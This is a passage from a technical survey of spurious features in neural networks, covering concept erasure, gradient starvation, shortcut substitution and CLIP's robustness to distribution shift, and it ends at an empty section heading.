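The ratio can understate how many directions invariance learning has to exclude. Exposing all three directions generally takes four environments, but judging by the ratio of 1.5, two or three would seem to be enough. The ratio also depends on the units. If we multiply the activations along the two weaker directions by √8, all three eigenvalues become 8 and the ratio becomes 3. A linear classifier can cancel this change by dividing the corresponding weights by √8, so the same proxies remain available. The rank is three before and after the rescaling. Neither the ratio nor the rank includes constant proxies.

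### Erasing a labelled attribute

Concept erasure provides a related measurement. Researchers choose a labelled attribute, such as gender, and remove directions from the representation until a classifier can no longer recover it. If gender is a spurious feature, the number of directions removed seems to be the number of spurious dimensions it contributes.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, removes the component of every representation that lies along the classifier's weights, and repeats on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing. In a test on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds and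 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it to 80.7%.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried to hide gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Running the procedure with 300 classifiers on representations from the language model BERT roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognized a profession, but lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions. If gender really occupied that many dimensions, a single two-valued attribute could require more environments than most developers have.

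A later method gets by with one direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the class labels. The covariance matrix has one column per class, and the column for class j is

$$P(Z=j)\,(\mu_j-\mu),$$

where μ_j is the average representation of that class and μ is the overall average. The columns add up to zero, because the overall average is the weighted average of the class averages. At most k − 1 of the k columns can therefore be independent. A linear edit hides the attribute if and only if it removes every direction that these columns span, which means at most one direction for a two-valued attribute and 27 for 28 professions. Of all the edits that do this, LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least.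 The guarantee is exact for the data that the researchers use to compute the averages. In new data the averages will differ slightly, so a faint linear signal can return.

### Why one method needs 300 rounds and another needs one

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, trace the disagreement to the coordinates in which a network happens to store its features. In their simplest example, S and N are independent random numbers with average 0 and variance 1, the label is the sign of S, and the representation consists of two measurements, S + N and N.

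1. The best linear classifier subtracts the second measurement from the first, which recovers S exactly.
2. Nullspace projection removes this direction. What remains is proportional to the sum of the two measurements, S + 2N.
3. The remainder still predicts the sign of S about 65% of the time, so the procedure needs a second round. After that round, nothing is left of the two-dimensional representation.
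4. LEACE instead subtracts the difference between the measurements from the first one. Both measurements then equal N, and one edit has removed the label completely.

If the representation had stored S and N separately, nullspace projection would also have finished in one round. In a larger simulation, the attribute needed two of eight dimensions. The iterative procedure stopped after two rounds when Jin and colleagues only rotated the coordinates. When they also stretched the coordinates by different amounts, it removed all eight dimensions in each of 200 trials. A version that measured angles using the covariance of the data stopped after two rounds every time.

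Theorem 5.1 allows any invertible linear mixing of the features, and its threshold doesn't depend on the mixing, so a count that changes under such mixing cannot be the spurious dimension. The two differed greatly in the GloVe experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the words by their position along the line from "he" to "she", so a single number determined every label, yet the procedure ran for 35 rounds. Its edits do hide the attribute from linear classifiers, which Jin and colleagues don't dispute, but the number of rounds is weak evidence that the attribute is high-dimensional.

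### Attributes that are partly non-linear

Both kinds of erasure protect only against linear classifiers. After the 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) found the same problem in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations from halfway through each model and tried to erase one of three attributes: sycophancy, the gender of a biography's subject, or the safety of a response. After LEACE, a freshly trained small network still beat always guessing the more common value by about 18 percentage points on average. They then also removed the two directions in which the spread of the activations differs most between the two values, and the lead fell to about 9 points. The two extra directions therefore accounted for roughly half of what LEACE had left behind, and the rest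 lay in patterns that neither the averages nor this correction for spread captured.

Their own method trains a non-linear classifier, nudges each activation vector in a direction that weakens the classifier's prediction, and repeats. It limits each nudge to directions in which nearby natural activations vary. Applied after the two simpler edits, it brought the new network within half a point of guessing in 35 of the 39 combinations of model and attribute, if they tolerated a loss of up to 10 points on a control task. Because the direction differs from one example to the next, there is no single number of removed dimensions to report.

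Gender was the hardest attribute to erase without harming the control task, which was to predict profession. Avitan and colleagues write that linear methods had already dealt with sycophancy, which is relevant to proxy goals because agreeing with the user is a plausible proxy for being helpful. But LEACE came within half a point of guessing in only 5 of the 39 cases, so it cannot have met that standard on sycophancy for all 13 models. The experiments also test what a classifier can read from a language model's activations, not whether the model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, uses that information.

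A linear classifier on a frozen representation cannot use the non-linear part, but the network may recover the attribute if the developer continues to train the whole network, or edits a middle layer and leaves the later ones in place.

### Subspace recovery on trained networks

Wang and colleagues tested whether removing spurious directions improves a classifier. They trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "nobody" and "never" tend to occur when one sentence contradicts the other. They then kept the last hidden layer as a fixed representation, shrank the directions that their algorithm identified as spurious, and refitted or adapted the final linear classifier.

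They applied both the averages and covariance versions of their algorithm to networks trained with ERM and with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group of examples. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | Unedited | One direction, from averages | Tuned number of directions, from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 63% | 76% | 82% |
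| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46% | 55% | 80% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66% | 73% | 74% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78% | 79% | 79% |

Shrinking one direction in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional representation gained 13 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA under ERM, so a single direction carried a useful part of each known shortcut. This is some of the best evidence from a real network for the low-rank reply. The covariance version gained more, but it also lowered ERM's average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to 90%. Networks trained with group DRO gained little, probably because their training had already reduced their reliance on the shortcut.

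However, the experiment couldn't have found a spurious dimension above one, because each dataset has two environments and two averages differ along one line. Wang and colleagues explain that they therefore assumed a spurious dimension of one for the first version. They didn't know the dimension for the second, so they tuned it. The extra 25 points on CelebA could mean that gender occupies several directions in the network, or that the covariances identified a better direction than the averages did.

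The choice of environments also favoured a low number. Wang and colleagues defined them by the value of the known shortcut, so one Waterbirds environment has only photographs with water in the background and the other has only photographs with land. The difference between the averages is then mostly the difference between water and land, which is a cleaner contrast than a developer gets when the environments are hospitals.

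The results were less favourable on a test with ten digits, each usually printed in its own colour, so that colour had ten values instead of two. Wang and colleagues used a version of the algorithm that pools information from all ten classes. Average accuracy rose from 58% with ERM to 79%, against an achievable 99%, and accuracy on the ten worst combinations of digit and colour rose from 2% to 40%. ERM's low accuracy may explain part of the shortfall, but removing even one known cue was much harder when it could take ten values.

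### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can look for directions that respond to an unintended signal and count how many they have to set to zero before the model stops using the signal.

The number of ablated dictionary entries has the same weakness as the number of erasure rounds. A dictionary usually has more entries than the representation has dimensions, so the entries can't all be linearly independent, and twenty ablated entries might span only five dimensions. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary, because a larger one may split "female" into narrower entries for pronouns, first names and family roles even though the model is the same.

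Finding the right entries is also difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly if the spurious features are simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data. The paper also warns that the geometry of a model's representation alone may not reveal the model's spurious correlations.

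### Low rank by construction

LEACE removes at most one direction for any two-valued attribute, however the network encodes it. This limit comes from the number of label values, not from the network, so changing the labels can change how many directions LEACE removes. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which a four-dimensional representation correlates in four independent ways with a "concept" that is also a four-dimensional vector. LEACE then removes all four dimensions of the representation, even though some of the correlations are small.

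A low rank for each attribute also doesn't guarantee a low total. CelebA labels 40 face attributes, each with a mean difference of rank one, so together the differences could span up to 40 directions. They may span fewer, because attributes such as wearing lipstick and being male are strongly correlated (about 0.80 in absolute value, according to Avitan and colleagues). A given task doesn't require excluding all 40, but the low-rank reply depends on the total for every attribute that varies between environments, including unlabelled ones.

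Group labels that miss the relevant attribute can also mislead a method that relies on them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example that carries over to cows and camels. In one group of photographs, every green background has a cow, and beige backgrounds have cows and camels equally often. In the other group, every beige background has a camel, and green backgrounds have both equally often. Group DRO can give more weight to either group, but not to particular photographs within it. If the two backgrounds are equally common in each group, a green photograph is 50 percentage points more likely than a beige one to show a cow, however the groups are weighted. The method needs groups defined by background, and only someone who already suspects the background would provide them.

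### Measuring the total

To measure the total number of spurious dimensions, a developer would start with environments that nobody designed around a known cue, such as websites, hospitals or camera locations. For each label, the developer would average the activations in each environment, compute the rank or participation ratio of the differences between these averages, and repeat this with more environments. If the figure levelled off at ten as the number of environments rose from 20 to 200, that would support the low-rank reply, though the count would still omit proxies that are constant across environments. If it kept rising, the developer would not yet have reached the full rank of the variation.

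Sampling noise can easily make a representation appear to vary across environments in many dimensions when it does not. If a representation's true averages were identical at all 243 camera-trap locations in WILDS, and the sampling noise were independent and equally large in each of its 2,048 dimensions, the participation ratio would still be about 216. One correction is to split each location's photographs into two halves and compute the covariance between the averages of one half and those of the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average, while real differences between locations remain.

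None of the studies in this section measures how many spurious dimensions a learned representation carries. The erasure studies begin with a labelled attribute, and Wang and colleagues had two environments for each of their three main datasets. Zhou, Li and colleagues propose the median correlation range as a diagnostic, but it covers one feature at a time, so it cannot distinguish a thousand features that vary together from a thousand that vary separately.

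The intrinsic dimension of the activations, meaning the number of directions in which a data point can move locally, is not a substitute for a count of spurious dimensions. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and their erasure method works better when it takes an estimate of that surface into account. But even a curve, whose intrinsic dimension is one, can bend through every dimension of the space, so a linear classifier on points along it can use as many independent directions as the space has dimensions.

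## Experiments on which spurious features networks use

A representation may contain thousands of spurious directions that don't affect the network's output, and the simplicity bias reply to premise 4 relies on this. Experiments on small networks support the claim that trained networks mostly use the features that are easiest to learn. They give much less support to the conclusion that a developer can ignore the rest, because excluding an easy feature can lead the network to rely on a harder one it didn't use before.

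### Gradient starvation

A network learns a feature only while there are errors left for that feature to correct. Take a classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, and weights w₁ and w₂. Code the label y as +1 or −1, and write m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) for the margin, which is large and positive when the classifier is confidently right. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is then L = log(1 + e^(−m)), and a single example pushes w₂ in proportion to

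$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, the margin m is zero and the push on x₂'s weight is half of y·x₂. Once x₁ alone has raised the margin to 5, the push is 0.7% of y·x₂, about 75 times smaller, although x₂ predicts the label as well as before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of it for linearized networks with two classes and two features that overlap in the same examples. In that setting, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper also discusses a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to read the arrows gets every position in the book right, and then receives almost no gradient towards learning chess.

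The paper's remedy is to penalize large outputs, which keeps the margin small and stops the gradient from vanishing. On the coloured digits, with both training environments pooled into one, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, slightly above IRM's 67.1%. It helped the network learn the intended feature but did not stop it from learning colour. On blank images whose colour pointed to the wrong label, the network scored 9.4%, the same as ERM, while IRM scored 49.6%, close to guessing. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test environment, which a developer could not do.

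Starvation is strongest when the easy feature fits the data almost perfectly. If a feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, a well-calibrated classifier that uses it gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 on three quarters of the examples and 0.25 on the others. The average of 1/(1 + e^m) is then 0.375, not far below its starting value of 0.5. Noisy labels therefore leave plenty of gradient for learning other features, including proxies that are harder to learn than the intended feature.

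### Small networks that ignore most features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data with features they could rank by simplicity. Each input had 50 coordinates, and each coordinate predicted the label perfectly by itself. A single threshold separated the two classes in one coordinate, while the classes alternated in five bands in the other 49, so a classifier needed several thresholds there.

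To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples, which breaks their relation to the label. They then measured the network's AUC, or how well its outputs separate the classes. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing, while shuffling all 49 others left it at 1.0. The result was the same with one simple coordinate and 249 banded ones. Networks could learn the banded coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy without the simple one.

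The networks still preferred the simple coordinate when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the label with only 95% accuracy, while each of the others, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Six fully connected networks reached 94–95% accuracy on test data, and shuffling the simple coordinate reduced all of them to 50%.

Shah and colleagues also joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

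Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, looked for the same behavior in photographs. They passed each image through a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained a small network with one hidden layer on the resulting 2,048-dimensional representation. They then searched for a few directions in the representation that determine the network's prediction. To test these directions, they combined the representations of two images, taking the components along the chosen directions from the first and the remaining components from the second. If the network depends only on the chosen directions, its prediction for the combination should match its prediction for the first image.

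The table shows the size of the subspace found, the network's ordinary accuracy, and its accuracy after swapping in another image's values. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Chosen directions | Ordinary accuracy | Other directions swapped | Chosen directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
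| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

A second network, trained only on the directions that the first did not use, also reached high accuracy, so those directions contained usable features.

Each direction is a weighted sum that can include all 2,048 measurements, so a rank between one and ten doesn't mean that a developer has only that many features to worry about. In the Gaussian model of Theorem 5.1, with equal variances, the ERM classifier depends on a single direction even if it gives weight to a thousand spurious features. A linear classifier for ten classes never needs more than ten directions, however many features it uses. The rank of three on Waterbirds also doesn't show how much of each direction is bird and how much is background. Swapping the ignored directions still changed the network's raw outputs by 25–39%, although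 the predicted class usually stayed the same.

### Learning rate and model size

These studies used artificial data or small networks, and later work found that the strength of the bias depends on how developers train the network. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on data ranging from synthetic patterns to CelebA and Waterbirds. They found across datasets, architectures and optimizers that larger learning rates made networks more robust to spurious correlations and increased their use of the intended features. They also argue that hidden spurious correlations explain part of the known benefit of large learning rates in ordinary image classification.

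They attribute the effect to examples on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label and the network is confidently wrong. The gradient equation shows why these examples can have a large effect. Suppose a network classifies digits by colour, with a margin m of 5 where colour agrees with the label and −5 where it disagrees. If colour disagrees in 2.5% of the images, as in their version of the coloured digits, those images account for about 79% of the sum of 1/(1 + e^m) over all the images. A proxy that agreed with the label in every training example would produce no such errors, so this mechanism could not weaken it.

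Larger networks can rely either more or less on a proxy than smaller ones. In small synthetic experiments, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks were more robust when the intended feature was complex but fully predictive. When the classes overlapped, so that the intended feature was no longer fully predictive, larger networks relied more on the proxy, especially if few training examples broke the correlation.

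### Unused features that remain available

Shah and colleagues measured what a network's output depends on, but its representation can contain more. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) demonstrated this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on photographs in which the background always matched the bird. On test photographs, where background and bird could disagree, it scored 38.4% on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

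The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which could explain how it recognized birds, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of test images, in which the halves disagreed. The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's representation, using images in which the halves were unrelated. This classifier recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. It recovered the vehicles too when the halves disagreed in as little as 1% of the network's training images.

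Retraining the last layer in this way takes little compute, but it requires images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, so somebody has to know what the shortcut is. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

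If a network's output depends on the background but its representation retains the bird, the intended feature can be recovered. The representation may also retain many other features, including proxies that the output doesn't use yet but could come to use.

Starvation doesn't reliably keep unnecessary features out of the output either. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a sheet of random noise, to a few training images of one class. The networks didn't need the pattern, because the images already indicated the class. Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than one divided by the number of classes. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three of at least 50,000 training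 images was enough to raise this frequency significantly on all three datasets.

Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Comparing environments wouldn't have helped much, because three examples are too few to estimate how a correlation varies between environments. Weight decay and random noise added to the inputs weakened the effect. Strong noise across a whole image is an easy feature, so the experiment shows that easy features can be rare, but it doesn't show that networks pick up every rare coincidence.

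### Substitution of one shortcut by the next

If several easy features predict the label, excluding one can make the network rely on another. Gradient starvation gives a reason to expect this. When the first feature no longer fits the data, errors return and restore the gradient towards every other feature. The network then learns the next easiest feature first, whether or not it is the intended one.

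Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with images of cars that a network had to classify as urban (such as sedans) or country (such as trucks). Each car appeared against an urban or rural background, next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both were misleading in only 0.25% of the 8,000 training images, or about 20.

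ERM reached 97.6% accuracy on data like the training data. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on test images where only the background, only the object, or both were misleading. A negative number means accuracy rose. Group DRO and subsampling need group labels, and subsampling discards images until the labelled groups are equally large.

| Method | Shortcut labels supplied | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
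|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Whenever a method had labels for only one shortcut, reliance on the other grew, by a factor of up to 3.9. Part of the increase under subsampling may come from the smaller training set. Balancing the background leaves about 800 images, and the object is misleading in only about 40 of them, compared with 400 in the full set. But group DRO keeps all the images and still more than doubled the drop for the unlabelled shortcut. Labels for both shortcuts reduced both drops but lowered accuracy on data like the training data, to 91.6% with group DRO and 71.1% with subsampling.

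Methods that infer the groups had the same trouble. One, EIIL, uses a briefly trained network to divide the data into environments. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so EIIL reduced the drop for a misleading background to 4.2 points but raised the drop for a misleading object to 24.7. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, and the drops became 21.5 for the background and 6.8 for the object. The easiest feature changed during training, and each division of the data exposed only the feature that was dominant then.

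The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark, and that adding a watermark to test images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points when they retrained only its last layer. Training on images with altered textures or backgrounds increased this gain to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. Large pretrained models gave mixed results. One model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 10.4 points when backgrounds became misleading, compared with 5.4 for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, did no worse than its comparison network on any of the shortcuts.

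Li and colleagues reduced both drops on the car images to under 3 points by training a separate last layer for each shortcut. The method requires a list of the shortcuts but not a label for every image.

For language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists measuring how shortcuts influence one another as an open problem. Recent work on building tasks for these models already assumes there will be several shortcuts. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a way to rewrite programming problems in rounds. After a panel of models attempts a problem, another prompt looks for one shortcut that all the successful models share, so that the next edit can remove it. The prompt also includes the failed attempts, because an edit could accidentally restore a shortcut that an earlier edit removed. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which creates training tasks for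 search agents, lists four kinds of shortcut to block. For example, one clue may be enough to identify the answer, or the model may already know it.

### Where the intended feature comes in the order

How much simplicity bias helps depends on how many proxies are easier to learn than the intended feature. Suppose a network uses only the easiest feature that its training hasn't excluded, and that in photographs of cows and camels the easiest feature is grass, followed by a watermark and then the animal's shape. The developer has to exclude the first two, which is feasible because it takes three environments by the count in Theorem 5.1. The network then fits the data using shape, and gradient starvation limits how much it learns of any harder feature, even if the representation contains thousands of other spurious directions.

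If shape is the thousandth easiest feature, 999 proxies are easier. By the same count, the developer needs 1,000 environments, which is the original difficulty. Simplicity bias now works against the developer, because it leads the network to use each easier proxy before shape. Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features tend to be simple. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that a network of fixed size relied more on the proxy as they made the intended feature more complex.

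The assumption that networks learn features in a strict order is also optimistic. In the car experiment, ERM relied on the background and the object at the same time, and noisy labels leave a gradient toward proxies that are harder to learn than the intended feature. There can therefore be more proxies to exclude than those learned before the intended feature.

However, the number of environments need not grow with the number of proxies if the developer can list them. In the linear model with equal noise, the developer can use one ordinary environment and a second in which none of the listed proxies predicts the label. The second environment contributes a row of zeros to the matrix M, so the all-ones vector cannot lie in M's column space, and IRM excludes every proxy on the list. But the number of rounds needed to compile the list does grow with the number of proxies. In each round, the developer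 trains a network, finds the proxy it uses, varies that proxy and trains again, which is easy to do twice but would be impractical to do 999 times with an expensive model.

The training loss also doesn't show when to stop, because a network that has moved on to another proxy can fit the same data as well as one that has learned the intended feature.

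## Studies of pretraining data as a source of environments

The third reply to the infeasibility argument is that the proxies may already vary in the training data, even if a developer cannot list them. A corpus collected from the web mixes photographs from many countries and text from millions of authors. On this view, these sources would count as implicit environments, meaning environments within one dataset that has no labels identifying the source of each example.

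### What pooling does to a proxy

Ordinary training on a mixture of sources responds to the average correlation. Suppose a dataset has two sources, and a proxy agrees with the label in 95% of the examples from the first source and 5% of those from the second. If the sources are equally large, the proxy agrees with the label half the time overall. It is then useless by itself, and ERM has no reason to adopt it. If the first source supplies 90% of the data, the proxy agrees with the label in

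$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=86\%$$

of all examples. In the coloured digits, the shape predicts the label 75% of the time, so a proxy like this would be the better predictor whenever the first source supplied more than about 78% of the pool. IRM with environment labels would reject it at any split, because 95% and 5% are different.

Pooling therefore requires the spurious correlations to cancel across sources, while invariance learning only requires them to differ. In the Gaussian model of Theorem 5.1, ERM with a linear classifier ignores the spurious features if their averages, weighted by the size of each source, add up to zero. Two equally sized sources with opposite averages would meet this condition even with a thousand spurious features, but a million sources whose averages all have the same sign would not.

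The best case for web data is that spurious correlations point in random directions across its sources. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features with noise variance 1, and that in each source the average of every feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The pooled averages shrink as the number of equally large sources grows, but a classifier can combine what remains across all 1,000 features. With 1,000 sources, the best linear classifier using only spurious features would still be about 78% accurate on the pool. With 10,000 it would be about 59% accurate. So the sources have to outnumber the spurious features several times over, which is plausible for the web. Pooling doesn't shrink any spurious correlation that the sources share.

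Cancellation also fails if the network can recognize the source. If the two sources in the first example are photographs and drawings, a network that can tell them apart can follow the proxy in photographs and do the opposite in drawings. It is then right 95% of the time in both, even when the data are pooled in equal parts.

### CLIP and the training distribution

Most of the evidence on web data comes from CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together to match each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest. ImageNet classifiers typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set, while the original CLIP models lost 6.

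Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of this improvement. They measured effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that more accurate models also do better on shifted data. A curve β, fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, predicts accuracy on the shifted test set D₂ from accuracy on the standard test set D₁. The effective robustness of a new model f is its distance above that curve:

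$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{D_2}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D_1}(f)\big).$$

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the distribution the images come from, the captions, the wording of the phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss that matches images to captions. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained two models on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels. Both followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Varying the test phrases in over a hundred ways didn't explain CLIP's robustness, and neither did applying several contrastive losses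 to ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness.

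This is good evidence for the third reply, particularly because years of research on training algorithms had produced no robustness gains on these test sets. It doesn't show why a more diverse distribution helps. CLIP might have learned features that work in new environments, or its training data might have contained the test environments.

### Removing images that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a version of the second explanation. ImageNet-Sketch, one of the shifted test sets, consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects. About 3.1% of these sketches have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M reached up to 69% accuracy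 on sketches with duplicates in that collection and 35% on sketches without similar counterparts.

The researchers measured similarity with a CLIP model's image representation. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch, so that LAION was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on standard photographs would be expected to score about 14%.

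Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of the gap. However, the method removes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles a test sketch of a dog, and leaves most sketches of other things in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they did not try to remove whole domains (their word for environments), because they had no reliable way to tell which images belong to one.

### Training on photographs alone

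A year later, the same five researchers and two others built the missing classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). It separates photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 random images from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, which has about 200 million images, and 12,000 more from standard test sets. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine-grained texture, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it had elements of both or neither.

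The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose one for photographs and another for renditions. Each had to reach 98% precision on held-out images, so that about 2% of the images it accepted would be wrong. At that setting, the classifiers found 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions, and the researchers discarded the rest. This left LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

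The classifiers also showed that the 2023 experiment's most heavily pruned training set still contained more than 11 million renditions, at least 6.4% of its images.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of which contain photographs and seven of which contain renditions.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
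|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them, but its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than with a random sample. This makes it unlikely that LAION-Natural was just a worse dataset. The loss also didn't shrink with more data. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs reached only about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on mixed data, for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. For generalizing to renditions, then, tens of millions of photographs from every kind of website amounted to a single environment.

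In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the ratio of photographs to renditions. With the total size fixed, overall accuracy was highest with one to three photographs per rendition according to the paper's text, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives the reverse ratio. When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Photographs therefore teach models something useful about drawings, but adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

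A very small share of renditions in the training data may not be enough for a model to do well on sketches. Based on the classifiers, renditions make up an estimated 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set and 7.9% to 13.9% of the web data. ImageNet models do poorly on sketches despite those few thousand renditions, although ImageNet is also much smaller than the web data.

The experiment doesn't establish that renditions teach a network to ignore a proxy. A plausible proxy is texture, which image networks tend to rely on and which drawings mostly lack. A network trained on both photographs and drawings could learn to use shape everywhere, or it could keep using texture in photographs and learn drawings as a separate case. Accuracy on photographs stayed nearly the same, which fits either possibility. The second would leave the network vulnerable to misleading textures in a third environment,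 and no score in the table measures that.

The researchers expect similar results for other domains and larger datasets, but they tested only photographs against renditions. Their result also qualifies the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that the training distribution explains CLIP's robustness. That conclusion holds, but CLIP's robustness to renditions comes mostly from having renditions in its training data. An earlier study by Thao Nguyen and others, which both of Mayilvahanan's papers cite, found that a model trained on a mixture of two sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding a source can therefore dilute the benefit of another.

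### Shortcuts that survive web-scale training

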